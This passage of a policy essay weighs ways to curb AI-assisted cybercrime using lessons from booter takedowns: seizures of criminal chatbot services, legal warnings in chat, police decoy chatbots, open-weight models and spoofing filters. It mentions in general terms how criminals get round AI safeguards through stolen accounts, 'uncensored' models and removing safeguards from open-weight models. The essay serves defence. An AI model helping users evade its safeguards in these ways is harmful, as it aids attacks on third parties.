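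A civil lawsuit is a good fit for this sort of group because it doesn't require an arrest. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* found that arresting and sentencing individuals had little lasting effect on booters, partly because operators and customers live in so many countries. A court order against a domain name works wherever the owner lives, as long as the registrar obeys the court.

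Two cases from 2026 combined both approaches. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) describes a service that helped customers break into accounts, search stolen inboxes and find the most profitable fraud. Microsoft and a health-sector security group took it offline with a court's permission in September, and British police arrested two men, who are on bail. Tom's Hardware's *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites* reports that the FBI and Google acted against a service that sold ready-made scam websites and allegedly taught subscribers to get code from Google's Gemini. The FBI seized servers and payment wallets.

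These services' prices suggest whom the takedowns affect. An ordinary booter costs $120 to $240 a year, whereas the service in Greig's report charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month, or $7,500 for the first year. People who pay that much expect to earn it back and will probably look for a replacement. The scam-website kit started at $88 a week, which is still a lot for someone who is just curious. Takedowns of expensive services may therefore do more to raise criminals' costs than to keep novices out.

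Sellers can also return under another name, as about half of the booters seized in December 2022 did. With AI, somebody else may take over the old name. After one notorious criminal chatbot shut down in August 2023, unrelated sellers began using its name for products that shared none of its code, according to Rapid7. But an AI reseller gets its attack capacity from other people's accounts, and the AI company can cancel every one it identifies on the day of the seizure. When the FBI seized booter websites in 2018, the reflectors stayed online for anyone to use.

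### Warnings in search results and in the chat

Police could buy search adverts for terms like "uncensored hacking AI", as the National Crime Agency did for booters. The adverts would reach people looking for a criminal product, but most novices who use AI don't need to look for one because they already have a chatbot open. A warning in the chat would reach them when they ask for help with an attack.

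AI companies already interrupt some requests, but they don't use the interruption as a warning. OpenAI published the notice that its ordinary model showed in May 2026 when someone asked for a working exploit for a known flaw. The notice said the system had flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, suggested rephrasing the request "if this seems wrong", and linked to the verification programme, but it didn't mention the law. That is sensible for the security professional it seems to be written for, but for a curious 15-year-old it is closer to an invitation to try again than to a warning like "DDoS is illegal".

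No published experiment seems to have tested whether a legal warning from a chatbot changes what people do next. The evidence from police adverts and from warning banners on decoy computers is mixed. An AI company could test the effect of a chatbot warning more cheaply than any police force could, by showing a random half of its flagged users the present notice and the other half the same notice with a sentence about the law.

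If 20 percent of flagged users tried again within a day and the warning lowered this to 17 percent, the relative fall would be 15 percent, about the size of the British adverts' apparent effect. A trial with about 2,600 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The analysis would need to include requests that the filter missed, because a user who learned to ask more discreetly would otherwise be counted as a success.

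The warning would probably be less effective against serious hacking than it was against booting. The police adverts could correct a mistaken belief that booting was legal, but few people think that ransomware is legal. A warning can correct more misconceptions where the law is less obvious to a teenager, as with testing a school's website for flaws without permission or making sexual images of a classmate.

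False alarms are the main drawback. Security students and software developers often trigger these filters, and being told that you may be committing a crime is more offensive than being told that a request was flagged. Wording such as "doing this to a system without the owner's permission is illegal" would help because it doesn't accuse the user. Some users may also treat a warning as a dare, as Bada and colleagues found in other crime-prevention schemes, which is another reason to run a trial before adopting warnings everywhere.

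### Fake criminal AI services

Police could set up a chatbot advertised as having no safeguards, or a shop advertised as selling cheap access to Claude, and wait for customers. No police force has said it has done this. Experienced forum members already suspect that criminal chatbots are traps, so one confirmed case might frighten off a fair number of buyers, especially novices who have no trusted seller.

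Like the National Crime Agency's fake booters, a fake chatbot could take a registration, show a warning and stop there. Letting the conversation continue could reveal what the user is planning, which a booter's order form can't do, but police would then have to choose between giving criminal help and stalling. An AI that keeps a hesitant user talking about an attack comes close to encouraging it, so the entrapment objection, which was weak against the fake booters, would be strong here. The best way to avoid this objection is to design the decoy so that it never answers a question.

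Even a decoy that stops at registration would catch more innocent people than a fake booter does. A booter sells only an illegal service, whereas people want a chatbot without safeguards for many lawful reasons, including erotic fiction, privacy, and annoyance at a mainstream model that refused a harmless question. Sending them all a police letter would be unfair and would soon discredit the scheme. A fake shop that plainly says its accounts are stolen would be a better decoy, because anyone who tries to buy one knows it is stolen.

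### Open-weight models

Identity checks, bans and warnings in the chat all depend on a company running the model, so they don't reach someone who runs an open-weight model privately. OpenAI cited the expected spread of such models as one reason for giving defenders early access to its own.

The booter record suggests that restricting commercial models is still useful, at least against casual users, even when open-weight models are available. Far fewer people ran Mirai's free code than bought attacks from a booter. Choosing an open-weight model, finding a machine that can run it and removing its safeguards is more work than buying Bitcoin to pay for an attack. However, the comparison gets weaker every month. An AI system can guide someone through installing another one, an innocent request that safeguards would not block, and each new generation of models may do the same work on cheaper hardware.

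Several measures still work without a provider:

- **Hosting.** Most novices would have to rent a machine that can run the most capable models, or use a website that runs them. The companies offering these services have customers' payment details and could check who is asking for large amounts of computing power, or at least respond to complaints. Lawful researchers would face more paperwork.
- **Marketplaces.** Sites that distribute models could remove versions whose only selling point is help with crime. Copies would survive elsewhere, and a strict rule would also remove versions that safety researchers study, so this is mostly a way to make such models harder for beginners to find.
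- **Messaging and visits.** Search adverts, letters and workshops depend on knowing who is curious about crime, not on who supplies the tool.
- **Takedowns of sellers.** Rapid7 reports that some expensive criminal services claim to host their own models, which reduces their dependence on the big companies. Police can treat these sellers much like booters.

Restricting access won't stop a committed offender who owns the hardware and doesn't need a seller, so the remaining defence is to make the attack less worthwhile.

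### Making attacks pay less

Reflection attacks depend on forged sender addresses, and the network where an attack starts can stop it by dropping outgoing packets whose sender address doesn't belong to that network. Engineers have recommended this since the late 1990s. If every network did it, the attack type most associated with booters would disappear, no matter how many people wanted to buy it or had an AI system to help them. Lawful users would lose almost nothing, because ordinary customers have no reason to forge their addresses.

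A network that filters out forged packets protects other networks' customers rather than its own, which is the obstacle to adoption. Governments could require filtering, but a country's law covers only its own networks, and booters need just one host that doesn't filter. Ben Collier and Richard Clayton, two of the researchers who measured the 2016–18 booter closures, have studied another approach, peer pressure among network operators. Because networks need each other to carry their traffic, an operator that ignores complaints about forged packets risks its standing with the engineers it relies on, and eventually its connections.

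Filtering won't end denial-of-service attacks, because botnets don't need forged addresses and booters have already been moving towards botnets. But the switch takes more skill and forces a booter to compete for infected devices.

For break-ins, the equivalent is patching flaws and adding a second login step. Patched servers mostly defeated the AI-assisted attackers who got into the 600 firewalls. Newer agents will be more persistent, so the same defences will stop fewer people, but they apply regardless of which model an attacker uses. Discussing OpenAI's restrictions, a security executive quoted by Poireault similarly argued that a model's guardrails never controlled a defender's network. The controls that matter are in the defender's own systems, which should limit what any intruder can reach.

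Peer pressure might also carry over to AI. A company that rents out open-weight models to anyone, asks no questions and ignores complaints is like a network that lets out forged traffic, because it collects the fees while strangers bear the harm. But pressure only works on a company that needs something from those applying it. AI hosts don't need one another the way networks do, but they do need chips, payment processing and an internet connection, so the companies that supply those are the ones that could apply it.
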